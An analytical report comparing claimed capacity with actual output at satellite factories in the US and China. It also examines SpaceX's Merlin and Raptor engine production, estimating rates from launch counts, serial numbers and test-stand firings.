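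Boeing, which builds satellites itself and through its subsidiary Millennium Space Systems, produces them at closer to the industry's traditional scale. Boeing (2026) set a target of 26 for the year, which it said was more than double its 2025 output. It therefore built at most 12 in 2025, its best year since it bought the satellite maker Hughes in 2000. Amazon's Kirkland factory, at its claimed rate, would build 12 in about three days. This comparison somewhat overstates Amazon's advantage, because many of Boeing's satellites carry complex payloads made in very small numbers. For example, a dozen missile-warning satellites that Millennium is due to deliver to the US Space Force in 2027 carry infrared sensors from a new Boeing line.

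The Space Development Agency is the largest American military customer for small satellites, which it buys in groups called tranches. In February 2022 it ordered 126 communications satellites, 42 each from York Space Systems, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The agency wanted to launch about once a month starting in September 2024. At 21 satellites per launch, the three makers together would have had to deliver about five a week. York's first 21 flew in September 2025, a year late, and Lockheed's first 21 followed in October. Late deliveries of laser terminals and other parts caused much of the delay.

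Rocket Lab, which also makes small rockets, won an order from the agency in January 2024 for 18 satellites to be delivered in 2027. That is about six a year between order and delivery. It won an order for another 18 in December 2025. These companies may well be able to build faster than their orders require, but the rates they quote are weak evidence that they can. When manufacturers in Paris quoted rates of up to two a day in September 2026, their suppliers were describing 18-month waits for components, according to SatNews' *Satellite Primes Quoted Factory Rates of Up to Two a Day* (2026).

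The table puts the lines side by side, with launches standing in for production where the maker has published no output.

| Line | Peak achieved rate per week | Satellite mass | Opening to peak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Redmond | 70 | 575 kg | Over 6 years, perhaps still rising | Running |
| Amazon, Kirkland | 27 claimed; 12 on average since April 2025 | About 600 kg, estimated from rocket capacity | 2.5 years | Running; larger plant planned |
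| Airbus and OneWeb, Florida | 5.5 launched in 2021; 10 to 14 claimed | 150 kg | About 2 years | First order filled; smaller orders since |
| Planet, San Francisco | 2.6 launched in 2017; 40 claimed | 5 kg | About 4 years from first launch | Replacement batches |
| Motorola, for Iridium | 1.6 | 690 kg | Not published | Closed |
| Boeing and Millennium | 0.2 at most in 2025; 0.5 targeted for 2026 | Varies widely | Still rising | Expanding |
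| York | Not published; first 21 military satellites of the 2022 order launched in 2025 | Not published | Not published | Military orders |
| Rocket Lab | Not published; about 0.1 promised | Varies | Not published | Military and commercial orders |

Measuring output by mass instead of number of satellites changes the manufacturers' ranking. Planet's claimed weekly output of 40 satellites would weigh 200 kilograms, about a third of one Starlink. Motorola's line, at 85 satellites a year, produced about 59 tonnes annually, more than the 43 tonnes of satellites that OneWeb launched in its best year two decades later.

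### Why lines go idle

A constellation earns little until most of its satellites are in orbit, and an FCC licence sets deadlines for completing it. Owners therefore have reason to build a factory large enough to produce the whole constellation in a few years. After that, the factory only has to replace satellites that wear out.

Suppose a constellation has N satellites, the factory builds R a year, and each satellite lasts L years. Filling the constellation takes N/R years. Replacing it takes N/L satellites a year, so the share of the factory still in use is

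(N/L) / R = (N/R) / L

or the time taken to fill the constellation divided by the life of a satellite. At 27 a week, Kirkland would need 2.3 years to build all 3,232 of its first-generation satellites. If each lasted seven years, replacements would then occupy a third of the plant, or about nine a week. Many Iridium satellites lasted some twenty years, and Motorola's line could build all 98 in 14 months. Replacements would have kept it about 6 percent busy.

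This formula assumes that satellites are replaced at a steady rate. Satellites launched close together also wear out close together, so a new constellation may need almost no replacements for several years and then many at once. Few companies would pay trained workers to wait for the second order. Suppliers also move on to other products, and by the time that order arrives, the design has usually changed enough to need new equipment. Orders from another constellation could fill the gap, but its owner will want a different satellite and may prefer its own factory.

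SpaceX has avoided this so far because its satellites have short lives and it keeps enlarging the constellation and changing the model. Amazon is trying to do the same. Its new factory at the Port of Seattle has four times Kirkland's floor area and is meant to more than triple the company's capacity. Starting from 27 satellites a week, that would be over 80 a week, more than Redmond makes today, and Amazon's satellites are larger. Amazon has also bought 120 New Glenn launches to carry more than 5,000 next-generation satellites, starting in 2029 (Amazon, 2026). At its claimed rate, Kirkland could finish the first generation by mid-2028, so Amazon will have to either start building the new model well before those launches begin or slow the old line down.

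## Claimed capacity and actual output of Chinese satellite factories

Chinese factories have a claimed capacity of 4,050 satellites a year, slightly more than SpaceX's plant in Redmond. China launched 371 satellites in 2025, while SpaceX launched 8.5 times as many Starlinks. These figures come from SpaceNews' *China ramps up satellite production capacity amid constellation ambitions*, which cites a survey by the Chinese trade outlet Hello Space for capacity and McDowell's count for launches. A shortage of rockets explains part of the gap, but a shortage of paid orders probably explains more.

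### Guowang and Qianfan

Two internet constellations make up most of the planned demand for satellites. ChinaTechNews' *China Launches 27 Internet Satellites as National Megaconstellation Reaches Polar Milestones* (2026) puts the planned size of Guowang, a state project run by China Satellite Network Group, at 12,992 satellites, some orbiting below 590 kilometres and the rest at 1,145 kilometres. Qianfan, or Thousand Sails, belongs to the Shanghai company Yuanxin and would bring the combined total to about 28,000.

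Qianfan had 274 satellites in orbit after a launch on 3 November 2026, according to *中国“星链”走到商用前夜* (2026), a feature from the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察网). That fits the radio regulator's count of 256 launched by mid-September, published through 央广网's *千帆星座”组网卫星成功发射 卫星数量增至256颗* (2026), plus the 18 launched in November. Yuanxin had planned to have 648 in orbit by the end of 2025 but had only 108. It now aims for 324 by the end of 2026, which would take three more launches of 18.

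From January to early November, Qianfan grew by 166 satellites, or almost four a week, compared with about one a week in 2025. Growth did not speed up during the year. *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone* (Xin, 2026) put the number in orbit at 201 on 10 June, so the constellation grew by four satellites a week before that date and 3.5 a week after it.

Guowang's satellites are harder to count because official announcements number each group but don't say how many satellites it contains. ChinaTechNews reported 27 satellites on one rocket in October, apparently because it misread "27th group". The 30th group launched on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *China launches new internet satellite group* (2026). Trackers counted between five and ten satellites in each of the early groups. If later groups are in the same range, the 30 groups contain between 150 and 300 satellites.

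Guowang also has deadlines. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body that coordinates radio frequencies, reduces the rights of constellations that fall behind schedule. China filed for Guowang in 2020, so it has until 2027 to bring the first satellites into use, and must then have a tenth of the constellation in orbit by 2029, half by 2032 and all by 2034. To meet these deadlines, Guowang would need to launch about 400 satellites a year until 2029, 1,700 a year for the next three years and more than 3,200 a year for the last two. It launched about 13 groups, or at most 130 satellites, between the start of 2026 and late November.

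### What the factories claim

Genesat, Qianfan's main contractor, opened a plant in Shanghai at the end of 2023. Its general manager, Cao Jin, said at the opening that the plant could finish a satellite every day and a half and produce up to 300 a year, according to The Wire China. At one every day and a half, the plant would produce about 243 a year, not 300, even if it never closed.

Genesat has since signed a contract for a second plant. Advanced Television's *China’s Thousand Sails satellite plan at Phase 2* (2025) gives the plant's planned annual capacity as 150 satellites of about a tonne and 300 of less than half a tonne. 环球网's *从太空“基建狂魔”到数据“变现达人”,商业航天还差几步?*, a Chinese financial news report, gives a figure of 600 for the smaller kind. The 600 is probably the total for both plants, which would make Genesat's eventual capacity 750 satellites a year.

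China's state news agency, Xinhua, published two different accounts of capacity at a newer plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, owned by the satellite maker MinoSpace. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reported that the plant could make more than 150 satellites a year and finish one in 20 to 25 days. Xinhua's *위성도 공장에서 찍어낸다...中 우시, '규모의 경제'로 띄운 상업용 우주항공 산업* (2026), published a day later by the agency's Korean service and based on the same manager's remarks, reported that the line was designed to make 150 a year, that a satellite takes one to two months, and that 25 days is the theoretical best for some models. The line had been in test production only since the first quarter, and it produced six satellites in June.

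In December 2025, the operators of Hainan's "super factory" in Wenchang, next to a commercial launch site, claimed the largest capacity, 1,000 satellites a year (SatNews, 2025). A local official said in August that the factory had entered trial production (Global Times, *Satellite ‘super factory’ in South China’s Hainan enters trial production*, 2026), so the 1,000 is a target for now. The carmaker Geely's satellite plant in Taizhou, which opened earlier, has a capacity of up to 500 a year, or one to two a day, according to *Taizhou's satellite 'super factory' powers commercial space industry* (Chen, 2026).

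GalaxySpace, a private company, can make 100 to 150 medium-sized satellites a year, according to one of its engineers, cited in VOI's *China Pushes Space Industry, from Mass Satellites to "Gas Stations" in Orbit*. The state groups made their best-known claims in the early 2020s. The China Academy of Space Technology (CAST), part of the state rocket and satellite group CASC, said a plant in Tianjin would be able to build more than 200 a year. SpaceNews reported that the Wuhan plant of CASIC, a state missile maker, would eventually make 240 a year.

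| Plant | Satellites a year | Who gave the figure, and when | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesat, Shanghai | 300 | General manager, December 2023 | Capacity |
| Wenchang, Hainan | 1,000 | Operators, December 2025 | Target; in trial production |
| Geely, Taizhou | 500 | State media, July 2026 | Capacity |
| GalaxySpace | 100 to 150 | Company engineer, early 2026 | Capacity |
| MinoSpace, Wuxi | 150 | Deputy general manager, July 2026 | Design capacity; in test production |
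| CAST (CASC), Tianjin | 200 | Company, early 2020s | Target when announced |
| CASIC, Wuhan | 240 | Company, early 2020s | Target when announced |
| Jilin province, mainly Chang Guang | 400 | Hello Space survey, April 2026 | Capacity |

These figures are claimed capacities, not output, and add up to about 2,900 satellites a year, or 1,900 without Wenchang. Hello Space's total is higher, at 4,050, because its survey covers 36 operating factories, ten of them in Shanghai. The survey also lists 19 factories that are planned or under construction, which would add 3,310 satellites a year and bring the total to 7,360. SpaceNews found that the survey broadly agrees with the capacities that major plants have disclosed. This agreement shows that Hello Space copied or estimated the claims accurately, but not that the factories can build that many satellites.

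SpaceNews described the figure of 7,360 satellites a year as a theoretical maximum, and the estimate includes factories that have not been built. By August, the headline of *China steps up challenge to Starlink* (Chang and Yu, 2026) presented the same figure as China's target for annual output.

### How much of the capacity reaches orbit

In November, a securities analyst told the Economic Observer that China would launch an estimated 400 to 500 satellites in 2026. That is 10 to 12 percent of the 4,050 that Hello Space counted as operating capacity in April. Including Wenchang's capacity of 1,000 lowers the share to 8 to 10 percent. The share for 2025 was 9 percent.

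Output varies a great deal between makers. *In 2025, China Launched Nearly 400 Satellites....but Who Built Them?* (Curcio, 2026) attributes 201 of that year's satellites to CAST, its subsidiaries and the Shanghai Engineering Center for Microsatellites, a state institute that also builds for Qianfan. Their combined output had roughly doubled in a year. Long-established state makers therefore built more than half of the satellites launched, and dozens of other factories built the rest.

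According to Curcio, Genesat built one batch of the Qianfan satellites launched in 2025. A Qianfan batch is normally 18 satellites, or 6 percent of what Genesat says it can make in a year. Chang Guang, which makes Earth-observation satellites, launched 22, about 6 percent of Jilin's claimed capacity. Either company may have built more and stored the rest.

### Why the factories build so few

Chinese companies usually blame a shortage of launches, and they have good evidence. Yuanxin's chairman, Zhang Qi, said in March that large, cheap, reusable rockets were still being tested and that launch and tracking services were in short supply. The Economic Observer reported that the main commercial launch pads were almost fully booked for 2026 and 2027, so new customers would have to wait until 2028. One new pad was complete but unused because the rocket meant for it wasn't ready.

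But if rockets were the only problem, the factories would be adding about 3,600 satellites a year to storage. No Chinese maker has reported a stock comparable even to Amazon's, which reached about 600 after a year and a half of launch trouble. The industry also earned too little to pay for so many. Hu Haiying, who leads Qianfan's satellite development, put the cost of one satellite at somewhat over ten million yuan. At ten million each, 4,050 satellites would cost about 40 billion yuan. China's total revenue from developing and building satellites in 2025 was 14.3 billion yuan, according to the draft prospectus of the satellite maker ADA Space, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange. The factories did not build the missing satellites, unless most of them were far cheaper than Qianfan's.

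Customers have not ordered enough satellites to fill the factories, partly because the constellations earn little. Yuanxin had revenue of 1.15 million yuan in 2024 and none in the first 11 months of 2025. It raised almost seven billion yuan in August 2026, which would buy fewer than 700 satellites even if it spent nothing on launches, ground stations or staff. Chang Guang's output has fallen because it largely completed its constellation in 2024, the same reason OneWeb's plant ran short of work.

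SpaceNews reported that local and regional governments often support the factories strongly, and that some, such as a plant controlled by the Jinan Iron and Steel Group, are regional development projects. This may help explain why there are so many. A province that wants a space industry has reason to build its own plant even when a neighbouring province has spare capacity, and to announce a large production capacity for it.

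Hu gave the design life of a Qianfan satellite as seven years. If both constellations are finished and Guowang's satellites last as long, replacing all 28,000 satellites would take 4,000 a year, almost exactly today's claimed national capacity. The factories may therefore have been built early, and not simply in excess of demand, though no one has yet paid for most of the satellites they would make.

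Design changes probably matter less. The companies do not give them as a reason, and Qianfan is still trying to launch more of its current model. A factory might still hold back production of a model it expects to replace, and Yuanxin's planned service connecting satellites directly to ordinary phones, for which it launched its first test satellite in June 2026, needs a different design from the current one. Differences in satellite size are a bigger problem for the totals. MinoSpace's satellites weigh 200 to 500 kilograms and GalaxySpace's up to two tonnes, so the sum of their yearly numbers is a poor measure of how much work the factories could do.

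The investment banker Geng Jiashuai told the Economic Observer that the constellations' plans call for more than a thousand satellites a year, which would take more than a hundred launches. If he is right, a shortage of rockets explains the gap between the 450 or so satellites that China launches a year now and roughly a thousand, but no customer is ready yet for the other 3,000 satellites of claimed capacity.

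### Rockets and engines

Most Chinese rockets fly once, so the number of flights is a good measure of how many the factories build. Flights of the Long March family, which CASC makes, are numbered consecutively. *China launches new satellite group for commercial constellation* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a launch on 4 June was the 648th. *卫星互联网低轨24组卫星发射成功* (付, 2026), a report on Guowang's 24th group, gives 16 August as the date of the 663rd. Fifteen flights in 73 days is equivalent to 75 a year.

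To sustain that rate, CASC has to build about 75 first stages a year, more than nine times the eight new boosters SpaceX needed for its 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025. China therefore builds more boosters than SpaceX but gets fewer flights from them. Many Long March rockets are smaller than a Falcon 9, so the difference in production is smaller when measured in tonnes.

The same flights give a rough estimate of engine production. Liquid-fuelled Long March rockets use between three main engines (Long March 6A) and twelve (Long March 5), so 75 flights would use between 225 and 900 engines, though a few of those flights used solid fuel. This range excludes engines that makers only test or store. Many of the newer models, including those that carry Guowang and Qianfan satellites, burn kerosene in their first stages.

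Methane engines are much scarcer. The private company LandSpace launched ten Qianfan satellites on its methane-fuelled Zhuque-2E on 15 September, according to Yicai Global's *LandSpace Launches 10 Satellites for China's Starlink-Like Project*. That rocket's number, Y7, suggests it was about the seventh of its type. Each has five main engines, so the model has used about 35 since its first flight in 2024, fewer than one Starship carries. LandSpace also makes engines for its larger Zhuque-3.

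Private companies have begun to launch some of the satellites that would otherwise need a Long March. CAS Space's Kinetica-2 carried 18 Qianfan satellites on 3 November, on only its second flight (Deng, 2026, *Chinese private rocket launches 18 satellites, boosting low-orbit internet constellation*). Until recently, only a few state models, such as the Long March 6A and 8, could launch that many at once. According to SpaceNews, CASC has been preparing to mass-produce a medium-sized Long March for Guowang, with new production, test and launch facilities.

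Launch pads may be improving faster than expected. The brokerage Minsheng Securities put the combined capacity of Hainan's first two commercial pads at 32 launches a year, according to China Daily (2025). The Economic Observer found that by November 2026 two launches a month had become normal for a single commercial pad, and that the operators hoped for three a month in 2027. Two pads each launching twice a month would manage 48 launches a year.

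Reusable boosters would help more. LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and CASC's Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights in December 2025, but their boosters failed to land safely. The Long March 12B, also designed for reuse, carried satellites on its first flight in June 2026, and Wenchang is building platforms at sea for recovering boosters. Geng did not expect reuse to close the gap soon and named 2027 and 2028 as the years when launch capacity would improve most. If reuse works, China, which already builds 75 first stages a year, could quickly build up a large fleet of boosters, though it would still need a new upper stage for every flight.

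### Doubling times

CAST and CASIC together claimed capacity for about 440 satellites a year in the early 2020s, and Hello Space's total for claimed capacity in April 2026 was 4,050 a year. That is a ninefold increase in four to five years, or a doubling every 15 to 19 months. Claimed capacity must have taken longer than that to double, because the earlier figure covers only two plants and there were others.

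| Measure | Change | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed capacity | 440 to 4,050 a year | 4 to 5 years | More than 15 to 19 months |
| Chinese satellites in orbit | 499 to 1,166 | End of 2021 to end of 2025 | 3.3 years |
| Satellites launched | 371 to between 400 and 500 a year | 2025 to 2026 | 2.3 to 9 years |
| Revenue from developing and building satellites | 8.7 to 14.3 billion yuan a year | 2021 to 2025 | 5.6 years |

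The launch figures cover a single year, and the second is an estimate, so they hardly constrain the doubling time. The satellite count from the ADA Space prospectus covers four years, but it measures the number of working satellites in orbit at a given time, not yearly output. Revenue can grow more slowly than output if satellites get cheaper, as Qianfan's have. Still, these measures suggest that China's real output doubles every few years, much as Redmond's has, while claimed capacity has probably grown much faster.

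A growth forecast that used claimed capacity as its starting level would start about nine times too high. The launch figures give a better starting level, though they may understate how quickly the factories could increase output if money and rockets became available at the same time. The factories already have spare floor space and equipment, and filling a half-empty plant is faster than building a new one.

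The analyst who estimated that China would launch 400 to 500 satellites in 2026 expects the number to double to 800 to 1,000 in 2027. China made about 93 launches in 2025, with an average of four satellites on each. At that average, 900 satellites would take 225 launches, but at Qianfan's 18 per rocket they would take only 50.

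## Merlin and Raptor engine production

SpaceX needed about 237 new Merlin engines for its Falcon 9 flights in 2025 and about 130 new Raptors for its Starship test flights. Both numbers are estimates from flight counts, because SpaceX has published no yearly output for either engine. Engine production has grown much more slowly than launches, mainly because SpaceX lands its boosters and reuses their engines.

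### How a large engine takes shape

Merlin burns kerosene and Raptor burns methane, each with liquid oxygen. The burning gas leaves through a nozzle and pushes the rocket the other way. The propellants must enter the combustion chamber at a higher pressure than the gas inside it, or the gas would flow back up the pipes. *How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine* (Potter, 2026) explains that tanks able to hold such pressure would be impractically heavy, so large engines use turbopumps, which are pumps driven by a gas turbine.

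The combustion chamber is hard to make because the flame is hot enough to melt its walls. Cold propellant flows through narrow channels in the walls to keep them from melting. Usually, a machine cuts hundreds of these channels into a copper-alloy liner, and workers then bond a jacket of stronger metal over them. Much of the nozzle needs similar cooling. A leak from a channel can destroy the engine, so inspectors have to check the joints closely.

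The turbopumps are hard to build because they require precision. Their rotors spin at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute with very little clearance, and technicians have to balance each one. Merlin's turbine runs on gas from a small separate burner, which the engine then dumps overboard. Raptor sends all its fuel and oxygen through two turbines on the way to the main chamber, an arrangement called full-flow staged combustion. This produces more thrust from an engine of a given size, but one turbine has to withstand hot, oxygen-rich gas that would set many metals on fire.

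Manufacturers cast or print the pump housings and other complicated shapes. Casting requires a mould, heat treatment and X-rays to find hidden flaws. A printer uses a laser to melt metal powder one thin layer at a time. Engineers can change a printed design quickly because there is no mould to replace, but a large part may occupy a printer for days. If a part took four days to print, a factory building one engine a day would need four printers for that part alone.

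*SpaceX Reaches Milestone With 100th Merlin 1D Engine* (Boucher, 2014) relays SpaceX's account of Merlin assembly. Workers join the injector, turbopump, gas generator, thrust chamber, valves and actuators with tubing and sensors. The finished engine goes from Hawthorne, California, to McGregor, Texas, for its acceptance test.

SpaceX has not said how long each step takes. For large engines in general, castings and forgings tend to take longest, often many months from order to delivery, and the cooled chamber is also slow. Final assembly is usually much quicker, and the test firing lasts minutes at most. A long step does not necessarily limit the production rate, because a factory can have many castings in progress at once, but it does delay growth. If castings take six months, a factory that decides to double its output waits six months for the first extra set.

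### What SpaceX removed from Raptor

Raptor has gone through three main versions, each with fewer separate parts than the last. The first had many sensors because SpaceX was still learning how to control the engine. According to Everyday Astronaut (2022), SpaceX removed many of the sensors and much of the plumbing for Raptor 2, and combined many of the valves into plates.

Raptor 3 looks so bare that Tory Bruno, then head of the rival United Launch Alliance, mistook it in a photograph for a partly assembled engine. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, replied with a picture of the engine firing. TCT Magazine reported that SpaceX had moved secondary flow passages inside the engine's structure and added cooling to exposed parts. Aviation Week's *The Algorithm* attributed the removal of the heat shield to changes in the plumbing and wiring.

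Xataka On's *SpaceX Is Already Testing a New Engine for Starship* put the total mass per engine at about 3.6 tonnes for Raptor 1, 2.9 for Raptor 2 and 1.7 for Raptor 3. The Raptor 3 figure includes about 0.2 tonnes of other hardware that each engine requires. The article also reported that SpaceX had merged many parts into single printed pieces.

Fewer parts mean fewer joints to weld, seal and inspect, so assembly should be faster. But a flaw in one internal passage can ruin a large, expensive part that replaces several small ones. It is unclear how much faster Raptor 3 is to build, since SpaceX publishes neither schematics nor labour hours. Potter also found that nobody had taken a Raptor apart and reported on it.

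### How many Merlins Falcon 9 needs

Falcon 9 needed eight new boosters in 2025, each with nine engines, for a total of 72. Each of that year's 165 flights also needed an upper stage with one engine, bringing the total to 237. Without reuse, SpaceX would have needed 1,650 engines.

Reuse therefore cut demand for new Merlin engines by 86 percent. It also shifted production toward upper-stage engines, which have larger nozzles for use in space. These were one in ten of the engines on each rocket but 70 percent of the new engines needed in 2025.

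This method measures demand rather than output, so it doesn't account for engines that went into or came out of storage. It also leaves out engines that failed their tests and new engines that replaced worn ones on old boosters.

SpaceX announced its 1,000th first-stage Merlin 1D, the current model, on 1 July 2026, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Builds Its 1,000th Merlin 1D Engine for Falcon*. It had reached 400 in December 2017, so it built 600 in eight and a half years, or about 71 a year. That is close to the 72 booster engines calculated for 2025. The match is partly luck, because one figure is a long-term average and the other covers a single year, but it suggests that SpaceX fits few replacement engines to its reused boosters.

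Demand for booster engines could fall further. SpaceX has qualified its boosters for 40 flights each, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of its share filing. If every booster lasted that long, 165 flights a year would wear out about four boosters, and SpaceX would need only 37 new booster engines a year. In the first quarter of 2026, it launched 40 Falcons, only one with a new booster, so it needed 49 new Merlins, or 196 a year at that rate.

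Older statements about Merlin production mostly describe higher rates. SpaceX was building four engines a week in October 2014 and expected to reach five by the end of the year, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX Finishes 100th Merlin 1D Engine* (2014). Physics Today's *SpaceX to increase rocket production and launches* (2016) reported a plan to increase production from 6–8 rocket cores a year to 30 by the end of 2016. In May 2018, Shotwell believed the Hawthorne factory could produce one Merlin a day and two boosters a month, according to Teslarati.

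| Period | Figure | Engines a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 4 a week | 208 | Production rate at the time |
| End of 2014 | 5 a week | 260 | Target |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | 300 booster engines | 95 | Output, excluding upper stages |
| May 2018 | 1 a day | 365 | Capacity |
| December 2017 to July 2026 | 600 booster engines | 71 | Output, excluding upper stages |
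| 2025 | 237 | 237 | Demand, from flights |
| January to March 2026 | 49 in three months | 196 | Demand, from flights |

In the three years after 2014, SpaceX built about 95 booster engines a year, and its flights used roughly ten upper-stage engines a year. The total of about 105 is half the 2014 rate of four a week. Rocket losses in 2015 and 2016 interrupted launches for months, which would have reduced the need for engines. SpaceX also fell well short of its plan to build 30 cores a year, since 95 engines are enough for only ten or eleven.

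SpaceX built booster engines more slowly after 2017 than before, while launching far more often. The step from 400 to 1,000 engines is therefore a poor guide to how much Falcon's launch rate had grown, though BASENOR interpreted it as a sign of that growth. If output matched demand, combined Merlin output rose from about 105 a year around 2016 to about 237 in 2025, a doubling time of nearly eight years. Over the same period, annual Falcon 9 launches rose from 8 to 165, doubling about every two years.

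Merlin production may still grow. SpaceX's *Propulsion Engineer (Merlin Hardware Development)*, a job advertisement current in September 2026, includes helping Falcon "scale production and flight rate".

### Raptor production since 2021

Musk said in 2021 that SpaceX was finishing almost one Raptor every 48 hours, or about 180 a year, according to Teslarati. In July the company celebrated its 100th Raptor, and Musk announced a second factory, at McGregor, for volume production. He defined volume production as two to four engines a day, in a post reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX celebrates the build of its 100th Starship Raptor engine* (2021). Teslarati reported that the plant's target was 800 to 1,000 engines a year. The Hawthorne factory would keep making the vacuum version.

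In 2022 the Raptor production rate doubled to about one engine a day. Wccftech's *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines* cited NASA official Mark Kirasich for this, and Interesting Engineering's *SpaceX is building one next gen Raptor engine every day* reported the same rate.

The total of nearly 400 suggests that SpaceX did not sustain one engine a day for long. If the count dates from between late 2022 and Starship's first full flight in April 2023, SpaceX built about 300 engines in 15 to 21 months. That is an average of 170 to 240 a year, including a poor start in late 2021.

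Serial numbers are the best evidence for later years. Alcantarilla Romera reports in *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* that in August 2025, observers at McGregor saw a Raptor 2 vacuum engine numbered 580, the highest they had spotted. They also saw a Raptor 3 numbered 24 and a vacuum Raptor 3 numbered 8. A Starship has only three vacuum engines, so SpaceX can hardly have built 580 Raptor 2 vacuum engines. The numbering must also include the ordinary Raptor 2, and perhaps Raptor 1.

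If the numbering began with Raptor 2 in early 2022, SpaceX had started building 580 engines in a little over three and a half years, or 160 a year. If the numbering continued from Raptor 1, SpaceX had started another 480 in the four years since the 100th engine, or 120 a year. Both estimates may be slightly high because engines can receive numbers before they are finished. In 2021, the year of the 100th Raptor, SpaceX was already working on engines numbered in the 150s.

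BASENOR's *Inside SpaceX's Starship Factory* put the total at more than 600 Raptors by March 2026. This favours the lower estimate, because 580 Raptor 2s plus the earlier engines would already have exceeded 680. But the source is a vendor's blog, and "more than 600" may be an old figure.

The share filing allows the same demand calculation for Raptor as for Merlin. SpaceX counted 170 Falcon and Starship missions in 2025, including 159 with reused boosters. Subtracting the Falcon 9 missions leaves five Starship flights, two of them with reused boosters. The three new boosters needed 99 engines and the five ships needed 30, for a total of 129. Replacement engines on the reused boosters and engines lost in ground accidents would raise the total.

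| Date | Figure as given | Engines a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Almost one every 48 hours | About 180 | Output rate, according to Musk |
| July 2021 | Two to four a day when built | 800 to 1,000 | Target for the Texas plant |
| 2022 | Twice the 2021 rate | About 365 | Output rate, according to a NASA official |
| July 2021 to late 2022 or early 2023 | From 100 to nearly 400 in total | 170 to 240 | Average output, from totals |
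| To August 2025 | Serial number 580 | 120 to 160 | Average output, inferred |
| 2025 | Five flights, three new boosters | About 130 | Demand, from flights |
| May 2026 | 39 Raptor 3s on one Starship | No yearly rate | Minimum number built |

In April 2026, SpaceX fired all 33 Raptor 3s on one booster together, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. A booster with 33 new Raptor 3s flew in May (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and its ship carried six more engines. At least two more Starships have flown since. If both used only new engines, the three flights needed 117 Raptor 3s. These flights show that SpaceX can build the new model in some quantity, but no public evidence shows that it has reached the Texas plant's target.

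The Next Web reported that SpaceX flew five Starships in 2025 against a target of 25. Without reuse, 25 flights would use 975 Raptors, near the top of the Texas plant's target range. The plant may therefore have spare capacity, and its recent output is better evidence of how often Starship flew than of how fast SpaceX can make engines.

### The crisis of late 2021

In November 2021, Musk told SpaceX employees in an email that soon reached the press that the Raptor production crisis was much worse than it had seemed. Senior managers had just left, and their successors were finding that problems were more severe than previously reported. Musk warned of a genuine risk of bankruptcy unless Starship could fly at least once every two weeks in 2022. SpaceX was counting on Starship to launch a new generation of Starlink satellites that were too large for Falcon.

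Even a factory working normally at the 2021 rate could not have supported that schedule. Flying today's 39-engine Starship 26 times a year without reuse would take about 1,000 Raptors, more than five times the 180 a year that SpaceX had claimed. The crisis was therefore partly due to the ambitious schedule, although the supply of working engines also seems to have stopped. Teslarati reported that a delivery on 30 March 2022 appeared to be the first working Raptor to reach the Starship site in around half a year. The site may have needed few engines in that period, so the gap does not prove that production stopped.

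SpaceX ended the crisis by switching to Raptor 2. Everyday Astronaut's *Raptor 1 vs Raptor 2* reported that the company stopped making Raptor 1 once Raptor 2 production began in early 2022. The March delivery appeared to include the first working Raptor 2, and within three months these engines were accumulating at the site. The simpler design probably helped SpaceX reach its higher production rate in 2022, though the change of managers may also have helped.

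Starship made no full flights in 2022, but SpaceX did not go bankrupt. The company redesigned its new Starlink satellite as the smaller V2 Mini and launched it on Falcon instead of Starship.

### How test stands limit output

If the test stands can support F acceptance firings a week and engines need an average of n firings to pass, output cannot exceed F/n engines a week.

Alcantarilla Romera reported 24 Raptor firings at McGregor in one week of August 2025. At one firing per engine, that would be almost 1,250 engines a year, but SpaceX fired one engine 13 times in a row to test how well it restarted. If those firings are part of the 24, at most 12 different engines fired that week. Some of the rest were also development tests, including Raptor 3 work that raised one stand's record for the longest firing from 152 to 201 seconds.

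The same stands could probably have barely supported the Texas plant's target of 1,000 engines a year, or about 19 a week. If one engine in four needed a second firing, n would be 1.25 and the plant would need 24 firings a week. That equals the August rate and would leave no capacity for development. Counting only the 11 weekly firings outside the restart test, the stands could support about nine engines a week, or 460 a year. This is roughly three times SpaceX's recent Raptor output, so the stands probably did not limit production in 2025.

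Test stands were a tighter limit in 2021. Davenport, in *New Raptor Factory under construction at SpaceX McGregor amid continued engine testing*, counted five Raptor test bays on three stands. The newest stand could fire one engine a day, perhaps two. Teslarati reported that two new stands would together let SpaceX qualify about one engine a day, or 365 a year. A factory making 800 to 1,000 engines a year would have exceeded that capacity, and SpaceX has since added more stands.

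Test stands spend very little of their time firing engines. Even if all 24 firings in the August week had lasted 201 seconds, the engines would have run for only 80 minutes. Most of the remaining time goes on mounting engines, connecting pipes and sensors, cooling the equipment, inspecting the results and waiting for the next test. Faster handling could raise the limit without new stands. Noise is harder to avoid. Davenport described restrictions on noise and vibration that SpaceX had accepted at McGregor, where it also moved Falcon booster tests to a partly underground stand.

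New engine designs take up test-stand time before they add to output. By March 2026, according to BASENOR, SpaceX had fired Raptor 3 for more than 40,000 seconds in tests, equal to about 200 firings of 200 seconds each. NASASpaceflight (2025) described a "flurry" of testing in September 2025, when workers were still finishing the first ship of the new Starship version.

Merlin testing adds to the work at McGregor, although it needs different fuel and mostly different equipment from Raptor testing. SpaceX fires each engine alone and then tests the assembled stages. Davenport reported in 2021 that every Falcon stage, including upper stages, still went through McGregor. At 2025 rates, that would mean at least 237 engine tests and 173 stage tests a year, or about eight tests a week in total. SpaceX listed 16 test stands on its website in 2024 and lists 15 in its share filing. Some of these are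 for thrusters and rocket structures, so the number of stands is a poor guide to how many engines SpaceX can test.

### Rutherford, BE-4 and RS-25

Rocket Lab comes closest to SpaceX in number of engines. Its Electron rocket uses ten electric-pump Rutherford engines and flew 21 times in 2025. Rocket Lab does not routinely reuse Electron, so those flights used about 210 new engines, nearly as many as Falcon 9 needed. But a Rutherford produces about 25 kilonewtons of thrust, compared with 845 for a Merlin.

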